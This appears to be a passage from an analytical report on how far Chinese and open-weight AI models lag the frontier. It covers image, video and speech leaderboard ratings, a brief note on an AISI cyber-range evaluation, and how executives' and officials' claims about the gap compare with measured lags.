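Closed frontier models improved again in the autumn. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while July's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range has no human defenders, and a fault in it gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

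In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cites an open-weight lag of 4 to 6 months and on that basis expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If that lag is added to the release dates, open models would reach GPT-6 Astra's level between January and March 2027 and GPT-6.2 Astra's between March and May.

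Haigh's wording sensibly allows for a much longer wait, because the lag of 4 to 6 months applies to levels that open models have already reached, and Zero Energy is a long, difficult attack, the kind on which they have lagged most. Some defenders will also have less time than the lag suggests. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview for more than four months before GLM-5.3 came out, but organisations without access could not use that time in the same way.

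## Image, video and speech generation

The main rankings of image, video and speech models rely on people's preferences because there is no correct output to check against. Arena, which also ranks language models, and Artificial Analysis show people two outputs made from the same prompt. Voters choose one without knowing which models made them.

### From votes to ratings

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the votes become ratings. The calculation uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength, *s*. The probability that a voter prefers system A to system B is

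P = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. It then converts each strength to a rating, *R* = 400 × log10(*s*) plus a constant, which is the Elo scale used in chess. The constant is whatever gives one reference system a rating of 1,000. Written with ratings, the probability is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A))/400))

If A's strength is 4 and B's is 3, A should win 4/7 of the votes, or 57 per cent, and A's rating is 50 points higher. A lead of 100 points means 64 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 200 means 76 per cent.

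The model can also compare systems that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, it predicts that A would win 64 per cent of votes against C. This assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale, which is doubtful for video. Activant Capital, an investment firm, points out that video can be good in many ways, with Google's Veo leaning towards photorealism and OpenAI's Sora looking more painterly. A rating therefore depends partly on who votes and what the prompts ask for.

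Voters also favor whatever they notice in a short sample. In Arena's February 2026 scores, as copied by OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), Veo 3 had 1,340 points with sound and 1,256 without. Sound added 84 points, more than many of the gaps between rival companies. Developers may also be able to choose which version voters see. Singh, Nan and colleagues' *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers of language models did this on Arena.

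The lags below are calculated from ratings and release dates. Artificial Analysis gives only the month of release, so most of the lags could be wrong by up to a month.

### Images

OpenAI leads in image generation. On 29 November 2026, it had the three highest-rated models in the art category of Arena's image ranking (2026), with a top score of 1,422. Microsoft was next with 1,376, and the best Chinese model, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, had 1,307. With that gap, voters would prefer OpenAI's top model to ByteDance's about two times in three.

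In late September, OpenAI was also first on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with 1,195 points. Alibaba had the best Chinese model (1,088) and the best open-weight one (1,035).

The lead in image generation has changed hands often. Midjourney v6 ranked first when Artificial Analysis opened its image ranking in 2024, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. Based on the September 2026 ratings, the German company Black Forest Labs, Google, OpenAI and ByteDance each had the best model at some point between August 2024 and October 2025. Google and OpenAI then alternated in first place until OpenAI pulled ahead in April 2026.

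Stable Diffusion is the best-known case of an open model catching up. Stability AI released it in August 2022, four months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, but it did not match DALL-E 2 until version 2.1 in December. That was eight months after the announcement of DALL-E 2 and three months after OpenAI opened it to everyone. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October, has 455 points to DALL-E 2's 542, so voters would prefer DALL-E 2 about 62 per cent of the time.

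The table applies the same test to later leaders, using the September 2026 ratings.

| Leading system | First open-weight model with an equal or higher rating | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (542), September 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (548), December 2022 | 3 months |
| DALL-E 3 (776), September 2023 | Playground v2.5 (776), February 2024 | 5 months |
| Midjourney v6 (874), December 2023 | Infinity 8B (874), February 2025 | 14 months |
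| GPT Image 1 (1,010), April 2025 | Ideogram 4.0 Quality (1,011), June 2026 | 14 months |
| Nano Banana Pro (1,100), November 2025 | None by late September 2026 | At least 10 months |

Several of these figures depend on near-ties. If Playground v2.5 had scored one point less, the lag behind DALL-E 3 would have been 11 months. Black Forest Labs' open FLUX.2 [dev] scored only 10 points below GPT Image 1 after seven months. The last row is firmer because the best open model was still 65 points below Nano Banana Pro.

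Chinese developers caught up faster and then fell behind again. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 passed GPT Image 1 after five months, in September 2025, and had the highest rating until Nano Banana Pro came out that November. A year later, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, which scored slightly lower than Nano Banana Pro even though it came out eight months after it.

Changes in ratings can more than double a measured lag. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated the agentic version of Nvidia's open-weight Cosmos3-Super at 1,230 points. The earliest model with a higher rating was GPT Image 1.5, released five months before Cosmos3-Super. By September, Cosmos3-Super's rating had dropped to 993, below GPT Image 1, and its lag had grown to 13 months.

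Most of that drop was a shift of the whole scale, which doesn't affect comparisons. GPT Image 2 fell by 168 points over the same period, but Cosmos3-Super fell by 237, so their relative scores also changed. Such changes can come from new prompts, different voters or, if preferences don't fit a single scale, new opponents.

### Video

Chinese developers have led in video at times. In October 2025, Kling AI (2025), owned by the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, announced that its 2.5 Turbo model had passed Google's Veo 3 on both of Artificial Analysis' main video rankings. Early in 2026, Grok Imagine 1.0 took first place on both, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. Arena's text-to-video rankings then show a brief but clear Chinese lead.

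| Date in 2026 | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Google, 1,381 | Alibaba, 1,347 | −34 points |
| 12 May | Google, 1,372 | ByteDance, 1,457 | 85 points |
| 7 September | Google, 1,515 | Alibaba, 1,494 | −21 points |

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 caused the change in May. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* showed them tied at 1,211, with Google's Veo 3.1 at 1,094. With that 117-point gap, voters would choose either Chinese model over Google's about two times in three.

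Google took about two months to catch up with Seedance 2.0 at animating still pictures. Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* dates Seedance 2.0 to March 2026 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash to May. In late August their ratings were 1,191 and 1,182, a difference within the margin of error, and Google was ahead when the clips had no sound.

By the autumn, no developer had a clear lead in generating video from images. On 26 October, the top five models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* were within 13 points of one another, with error margins of 15 to 17 points each. They came from MiniMax, Black Forest Labs, ByteDance, Google and Alibaba. On 1 December, Arena rated Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 12 points above Kling 4.0, which corresponds to winning less than 52 per cent of votes between the two.

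The open-weight lag shrank suddenly with MiniMax's H3. In June, the best open model for video with sound was 235 points behind the leaders, and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro had passed that model's level nine months earlier. MiniMax launched H3 on 31 July and published the weights on 3 August, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026). H3 had 1,184 points on the August ranking for animating pictures. The earliest model with a higher rating was Seedance 2.0, so H3's lag was four to five months. Measured against Gemini Omni Flash, which H3 beat by two points, the lag was two to three months. H3 was first on the October ranking, and no earlier model had reached its level, so the lag was zero.

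The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* reports that MiniMax kept two parts closed. One raises the resolution and the other turns prompts and reference material into a structured form for the model. If the clips that people voted on used either part, the ratings exaggerate what someone can do with the downloaded weights. H3 was also weaker at making video from text alone, trailing Google by 53 points on Arena in September.

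Measuring a lead from a preview can be misleading, as OpenAI's Sora shows. OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 but did not release it until December. Kuaishou's Kling and Luma AI's Dream Machine both came out in June, so OpenAI was four months ahead by preview date but six months behind by release date. A blind vote comparing the three models was not possible in June because the Sora preview consisted of clips that OpenAI had selected.

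### Speech

The top of the speech ranking is also close. On 2 August 2026, Speechify's Simba 3.2 was first on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* with 1,229 points, followed by a model from Alibaba with 1,227 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS with 1,212. Inworld's Realtime TTS 1.5 Max had been first that spring with 1,208, and Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-TTS took the lead in early June.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026), the model of that name was Alibaba's first to lead the ranking. It came out one to two months after Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, which it narrowly beat. An earlier Chinese lag was much longer, at 16 months. OpenAI released TTS-1 HD in November 2023, and the first Chinese model rated above it on the August list was MiniMax's Speech-02-HD.

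Open-weight speech models took even longer to catch up. ElevenLabs released Multilingual v2 in August 2023, and no open model on the list matched its 1,097 points until Step Audio EditX in February 2026, 30 months later. But Fish Audio S2 Pro, an open model released the next month, came only five months after the first model with a higher score.

Both figures can be right because the frontier had hardly moved. Between November 2023 and October 2025, the highest rating on the list rose by only 30 points, from 1,102 to 1,132. At that pace, a 50-point gap represents more than three years of progress. Over the next nine months the highest rating rose by 97 points, a pace at which the same gap represents less than five months. The acceleration may have started earlier than the list suggests, because former leaders sometimes disappear from it. Inworld TTS 1 Max was level with some of the best models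 of February 2026 in the spring ranking, but it was no longer listed by August.

Listeners may also be judging the voice as much as the model. Artificial Analysis normally uses the developer's own voices, but open models often come with none, so it has them imitate recordings of professional actors. Its separate ranking with identical cloned voices avoids this difference. Most voters in the English rankings are native speakers from Britain or the United States, so the Chinese lag measured here is for English and could differ for Mandarin.

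### Are the lags shorter than for language models?

Chinese developers are closer to the frontier in video and speech than in language, where they were usually five to seven months behind in 2026. In images they are about eight months behind, which is at least as long as in language. Part of the contrast between language and video or speech could arise because the language lag is measured with test scores and the others with votes. But Arena's text ratings, which also come from votes, still implied a Chinese lag of about five months in March 2026.

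Open-weight models lagged further behind in image and speech generation than in language. The best open image model of September 2026 came out ten months after Nano Banana Pro, the earliest model rated above it, whereas Epoch AI's average lag for language is four months. In speech, the best open model was about nine or ten months behind by early August. Only video had a clearly shorter lag, and that result depended on H3.

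Model rankings change quickly. According to Activant Capital, a founder of the hosting company fal put the half-life of the top five video models at about 30 days through mid-2025, so half of them would lose their places within about a month. As with language models, rapid turnover can reflect staggered releases as well as equal ability among developers.

### Possible causes

Catching up would be cheaper if these models need smaller training runs than language models. Parameter counts suggest that they do, although they do not measure compute directly. H3 has 33 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek V3. Kokoro, an open speech model, has 82 million, and listeners would still prefer it to the August leader about 27 per cent of the time. Small specialist companies such as Speechify and Inworld can also reach first place, which no such company has done on the ECI.

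New entrants can narrow the gap quickly. Microsoft's first image model, from November 2025, was about as good as Midjourney v6, from 23 months earlier. In August 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced a model that was four months behind on Artificial Analysis' ratings. But Microsoft has plenty of compute, and Meta made a similar leap in language models, so this is weak evidence that image models are unusually easy to copy.

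Low cost alone does not bring open models close to the frontier. Open-weight image models still lag, partly because their developers choose to keep better models closed. Alibaba's open Qwen-Image-2.1 came out two months after its closed Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro and scored 53 points lower.

Access to video is another proposed cause. Owning a large video platform may help, but it is evidently not essential. Google owns YouTube, ByteDance has TikTok and Kuaishou has its own video app, and all three companies have led a video ranking. But MiniMax and Black Forest Labs have no comparable platform, and their models were level with Google's and ByteDance's in October.

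Chinese companies might also gain from being less exposed to copyright claims. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that six Hollywood studios demanded that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted material after a Seedance 2.0 clip showed the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. The demand shows that a Chinese developer can still face such claims. ByteDance has not disclosed its training data, so it is impossible to tell whether it gained anything from protected films.

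The evidence that American priorities changed is more direct. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut down Sora, and reportedly moved the computing power to coding and business products. Sora's daily users had fallen from about a million to under 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day. OpenAI's best text-to-video rating on Arena was 1,367 in both March and September, but its distance from first place grew from 14 points to 148. OpenAI's shift away from video explains its decline, but not why Google, which stayed in the market, also fell behind in the spring.

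## What executives and officials say about the gap

Public statements about how far China trails the United States have varied much more than the measured lag. According to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, some experts in late 2022 thought American technology was at least three years ahead. DeepSeek's R1 brought the estimates down to months, and new models from Moonshot and Alibaba in July 2026 seemed to bring them down to weeks. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, as the article points out. Epoch AI's estimates of China's lag since 2023 range only from four to 14 months.

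### Who gains from which number

Estimates of the gap vary enough that speakers can find a convenient one without inventing it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, yaroslavvb calculated a lag of 2.2 months, while CAISI estimated eight. Speakers may sincerely trust whichever estimate fits what they already believe.

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, has cited the small US lead over China as a reason to regulate AI less. In 2025, when he was the White House's AI and crypto czar, he put the lead at "only maybe three to six months", according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. Zuhair reports in *Chinese AI Models Trail U.S. by Just 3 to 6 Months* that Sacks also warned that overregulation could hand China the lead. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he called its results "concerning" and blamed bans on new data centres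 and the push for federal approval of new models. He had argued for lighter regulation for years, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

Other people drew different lessons from Kimi K3. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, while the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned the $1 trillion that American companies were investing. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that regulation is the reason. According to Fortune (2026), the model could lead either to looser controls on American companies or to harsher measures against Chinese ones.

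Officials who want credit for a lead have an incentive to describe it as large. In October 2025, after his department's CAISI had tested three DeepSeek models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that DeepSeek "lags far behind" and thanked Trump for his AI plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025).

Supporters of export controls can cite a large gap as evidence that the controls work, or a small one as a reason to tighten them. The American think tank IFP calls the controls the main and perhaps only obstacle to Chinese parity. It quotes DeepSeek's founder, who said his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. His remark supports the case for controls, but someone who wanted them lifted might say the same.

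American AI companies have reasons to describe their lead as either small or large. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* cites a columnist who called China's progress a "gift" to companies arguing against regulation. But investors like to hear that a lead is safe, and in July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. That month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had seen estimates of the gap as low as four months but claimed "a huge advantage" in computing and research, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI president says Kimi K3 ‘pretty good’*. Both statements can be true, because a developer with far less compute can still be only a few months behind.

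Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called Chinese models "excellent" that July but said there was "zero possibility" that China would displace American laboratories, according to Franco's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI*. Semiconductor shares had just fallen 12.5 per cent in a week. Both opinions suit a company that sells chips for open and closed models. Huang said openly that more use of AI would sell "a lot more Nvidia computers", according to ITPro's *‘These Chinese models are excellent’*.

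Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, promotes open models. Its technology chief described its report on them as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla says in a heading in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models have "caught up", but its own calculation puts them 4.4 months behind.

In October 2026, the state-owned China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, as saying that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and was now two to three months behind.

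### Claims beside measurements

Some speakers had less obvious reasons for their estimates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models were perhaps only "a matter of months behind" (Gülen, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*, 2026). In October 2026, JawaPos' *Huang Peringatkan AS agar Tak Remehkan Tiongkok dalam Persaingan AI dan Cip* reported that Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, put the lag at about six months. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, comparing Kimi K3 with the best public models of early 2026. OpenAI made the oldest claim in the table to American officials before it released o1-preview, according to The Washington Times (2025).

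Unless otherwise noted, the measurements in the table are ECI lags for the best Chinese model, and each range uses the same two starting points as the earlier table of Chinese releases.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Interest | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before 12 September 2024 | 4 to 6 months ahead of competitors | Seeking closer ties with government | 4.3 months from o1-preview to R1 |
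| David Sacks | 2025 | US 3 to 6 months ahead | Wants fewer rules | 5.3 to 8.5 months in May, 3.3 to 3.8 in July |
| Howard Lutnick | 1 October 2025 | DeepSeek "lags far behind" | Credits his government's policy | DeepSeek V3.1: 8.1 to 11.3 months at release; best Chinese model: 5.5 to 6.0 on 1 October |
| Demis Hassabis | 16 January 2026 | China "a matter of months behind" | Runs an American company's laboratory | 9.0 to 9.6 months |
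| Greg Brockman | 21 July 2026 | Estimates as low as 4 months | OpenAI's planned share sale | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Dean Ball | July 2026 | Kimi K3 equals the best public models of January to March in coding sessions | Works for OpenAI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Mozilla | 15 September 2026 | Open models 4.4 months behind | Promotes open models | Epoch AI's open-weight average: 4 months |
| Zhang Yaqin | Published 9 October 2026 | China 2 to 3 months behind | Chinese AI research | Kimi K3 in July: 4.4 to 5.3 months (ECI) or 1.2 to 1.6 (Intelligence Index) |
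| Eric Schmidt | Reported October 2026 | China about 6 months behind | Unclear | Kimi K3 in July: 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Executives and officials who gave a number were usually within two or three months of the measured gap. They may have been repeating published estimates, as Brockman said he was, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence.

The vaguer claims are harder to judge. Hassabis's phrase could mean a lag of two months or ten. Lutnick was right about DeepSeek, but Alibaba had a better model at the time that was only about six months behind.

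Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found that the length of task models could complete doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models could. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That extrapolation is based on little data, because METR tested no Chinese model for at least five months after November 2025.

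Anthropic expected models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, according to Franco. In under five months, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have matched its general capability in seven. If Anthropic was counting from the model's restricted release, its forecast was too slow for building exploits and about right for general capability.

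### Reactions to new models

Before Kimi K3, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro fell inside that range, but Kimi K3 gave them reason to reconsider. Within days of its release, Chow was writing about a lead of weeks, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China.

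The measured lag fell too, but by much less. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model was 7.1 to 7.9 months behind on the ECI. A day later, Kimi K3 reduced that to between 4.4 and 5.3 months. The first commentators had no ECI score to consult, and Kimi K3 did rank first in Arena's front-end coding ranking.

Opinions of Kimi K3 soon cooled. A week after its release, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* described the early technical verdict as "meh" because the model was poor at finding security flaws and used far more tokens than its American rivals. Expert opinion had also moved the other way. According to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote a week before the release that Chinese labs had too little compute to truly reach the frontier. After the release, its founder, Dylan Patel, said that a talented team and strong research had made up for much of the shortage.

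Zhang's account overstates the gap before R1 and understates it afterward. The first Chinese model to match GPT-4 came 14 months after it, not two to three years, and the average ECI lag in 2025 was still over six months. R1 did bring China much closer for a while, but the lasting reduction in the gap was a matter of months.

Claims about the gap also cluster around releases, when the backward-looking gap is shortest. Sacks, Brockman and Chow all made theirs within a week of Kimi K3's announcement, when the lag was shorter than at any time since late summer 2025. The gap grows between releases, but that growth isn't newsworthy. When Hassabis spoke in January 2026, the Chinese lag was close to its longest since R1, yet he emphasised that China was closer than had been expected one or two years earlier. People who follow the gap through public statements will therefore tend to underestimate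 its usual length.

### Which gap the speakers mean

Few speakers say what they are comparing, but Ball named the model, the kind of work and the period. The public models of January to March 2026 were between 3.5 and 6.4 months old when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The ECI supports his judgement, since it places Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March. Ball based his judgement on coding sessions with the model and said nothing about its other skills.

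Zhang equated two to three months with "a single model generation". But Moonshot has taken about six months between major models, while the American record has typically changed hands every seven weeks. A "generation" could therefore mean a lag twice as long as the one he gave, or a somewhat shorter one.

Barchart's *‘They Can Build a Hospital In a Weekend’* makes clear that Huang was talking about chips when he said that the United States is "generations ahead". According to JawaPos, he has also said that American laboratories still lead, but he did not say by how much. His "zero possibility" was a prediction about business, and it could come true with almost any gap between the best Chinese model and the frontier.

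Figures can also change meaning as they circulate. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla's first edition, in July 2026, put the score gap at 3.3 percentage points. The gap had been 8 points in January 2024 and close to zero in February 2025, so it had recently widened, though the article says it was narrowing faster than expected in the areas where closed models still led. The September edition measured the gap in time instead, at 4.4 months. By late November, Tom's Hardware was describing that estimate as three to six months.

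### What insiders know

Executives at the leading laboratories know about models that nobody outside has tested, so they could be better informed than any evaluator. The best evidence for this is a 2024 briefing in which OpenAI told senior officials that it thought it was four to six months ahead of its competition. R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, described the briefing at a conference in June 2025.

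Mulligan told the story after the outcome was known, which makes it weaker evidence than a published forecast. OpenAI also failed to foresee which laboratory would catch up first, and Mulligan called it "jarring" that it was a Chinese one. The company knew a good deal about its own model but evidently too little about DeepSeek's to predict this.

Executives know how long their own company waits before releasing its models but not how long a Chinese rival does, so they can easily overestimate their lead.

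Insiders also tend to withhold the details that would help measure the gap. In July 2026, Brockman promised "very, very special models" from the leading laboratories, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six weeks later. He was probably speaking from knowledge, but listeners could not have worked out a lead in months from his remark. When he did mention a number, he took it from other people's estimates.

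### How much weight the claims deserve

An unexplained number from an executive or official should hardly change anyone's estimate of the lag, because it may only repeat a published figure, and the speaker rarely says which one. A specific comparison such as Ball's is stronger evidence, perhaps as strong as one informal test of the model. A private forecast such as OpenAI's would deserve serious attention if the company published it in advance, along with its evidence.

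Statements that go against the speaker's interest also deserve more weight. Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), though ranking third was still good publicity. In the China Daily article that quoted Zhang, Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese research academy, described weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, added that China still had to catch up in high-end chips and basic model design. Neither estimated the gap in months, but Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest mathematics problems are consistent with the weakness in reasoning that Yu described.
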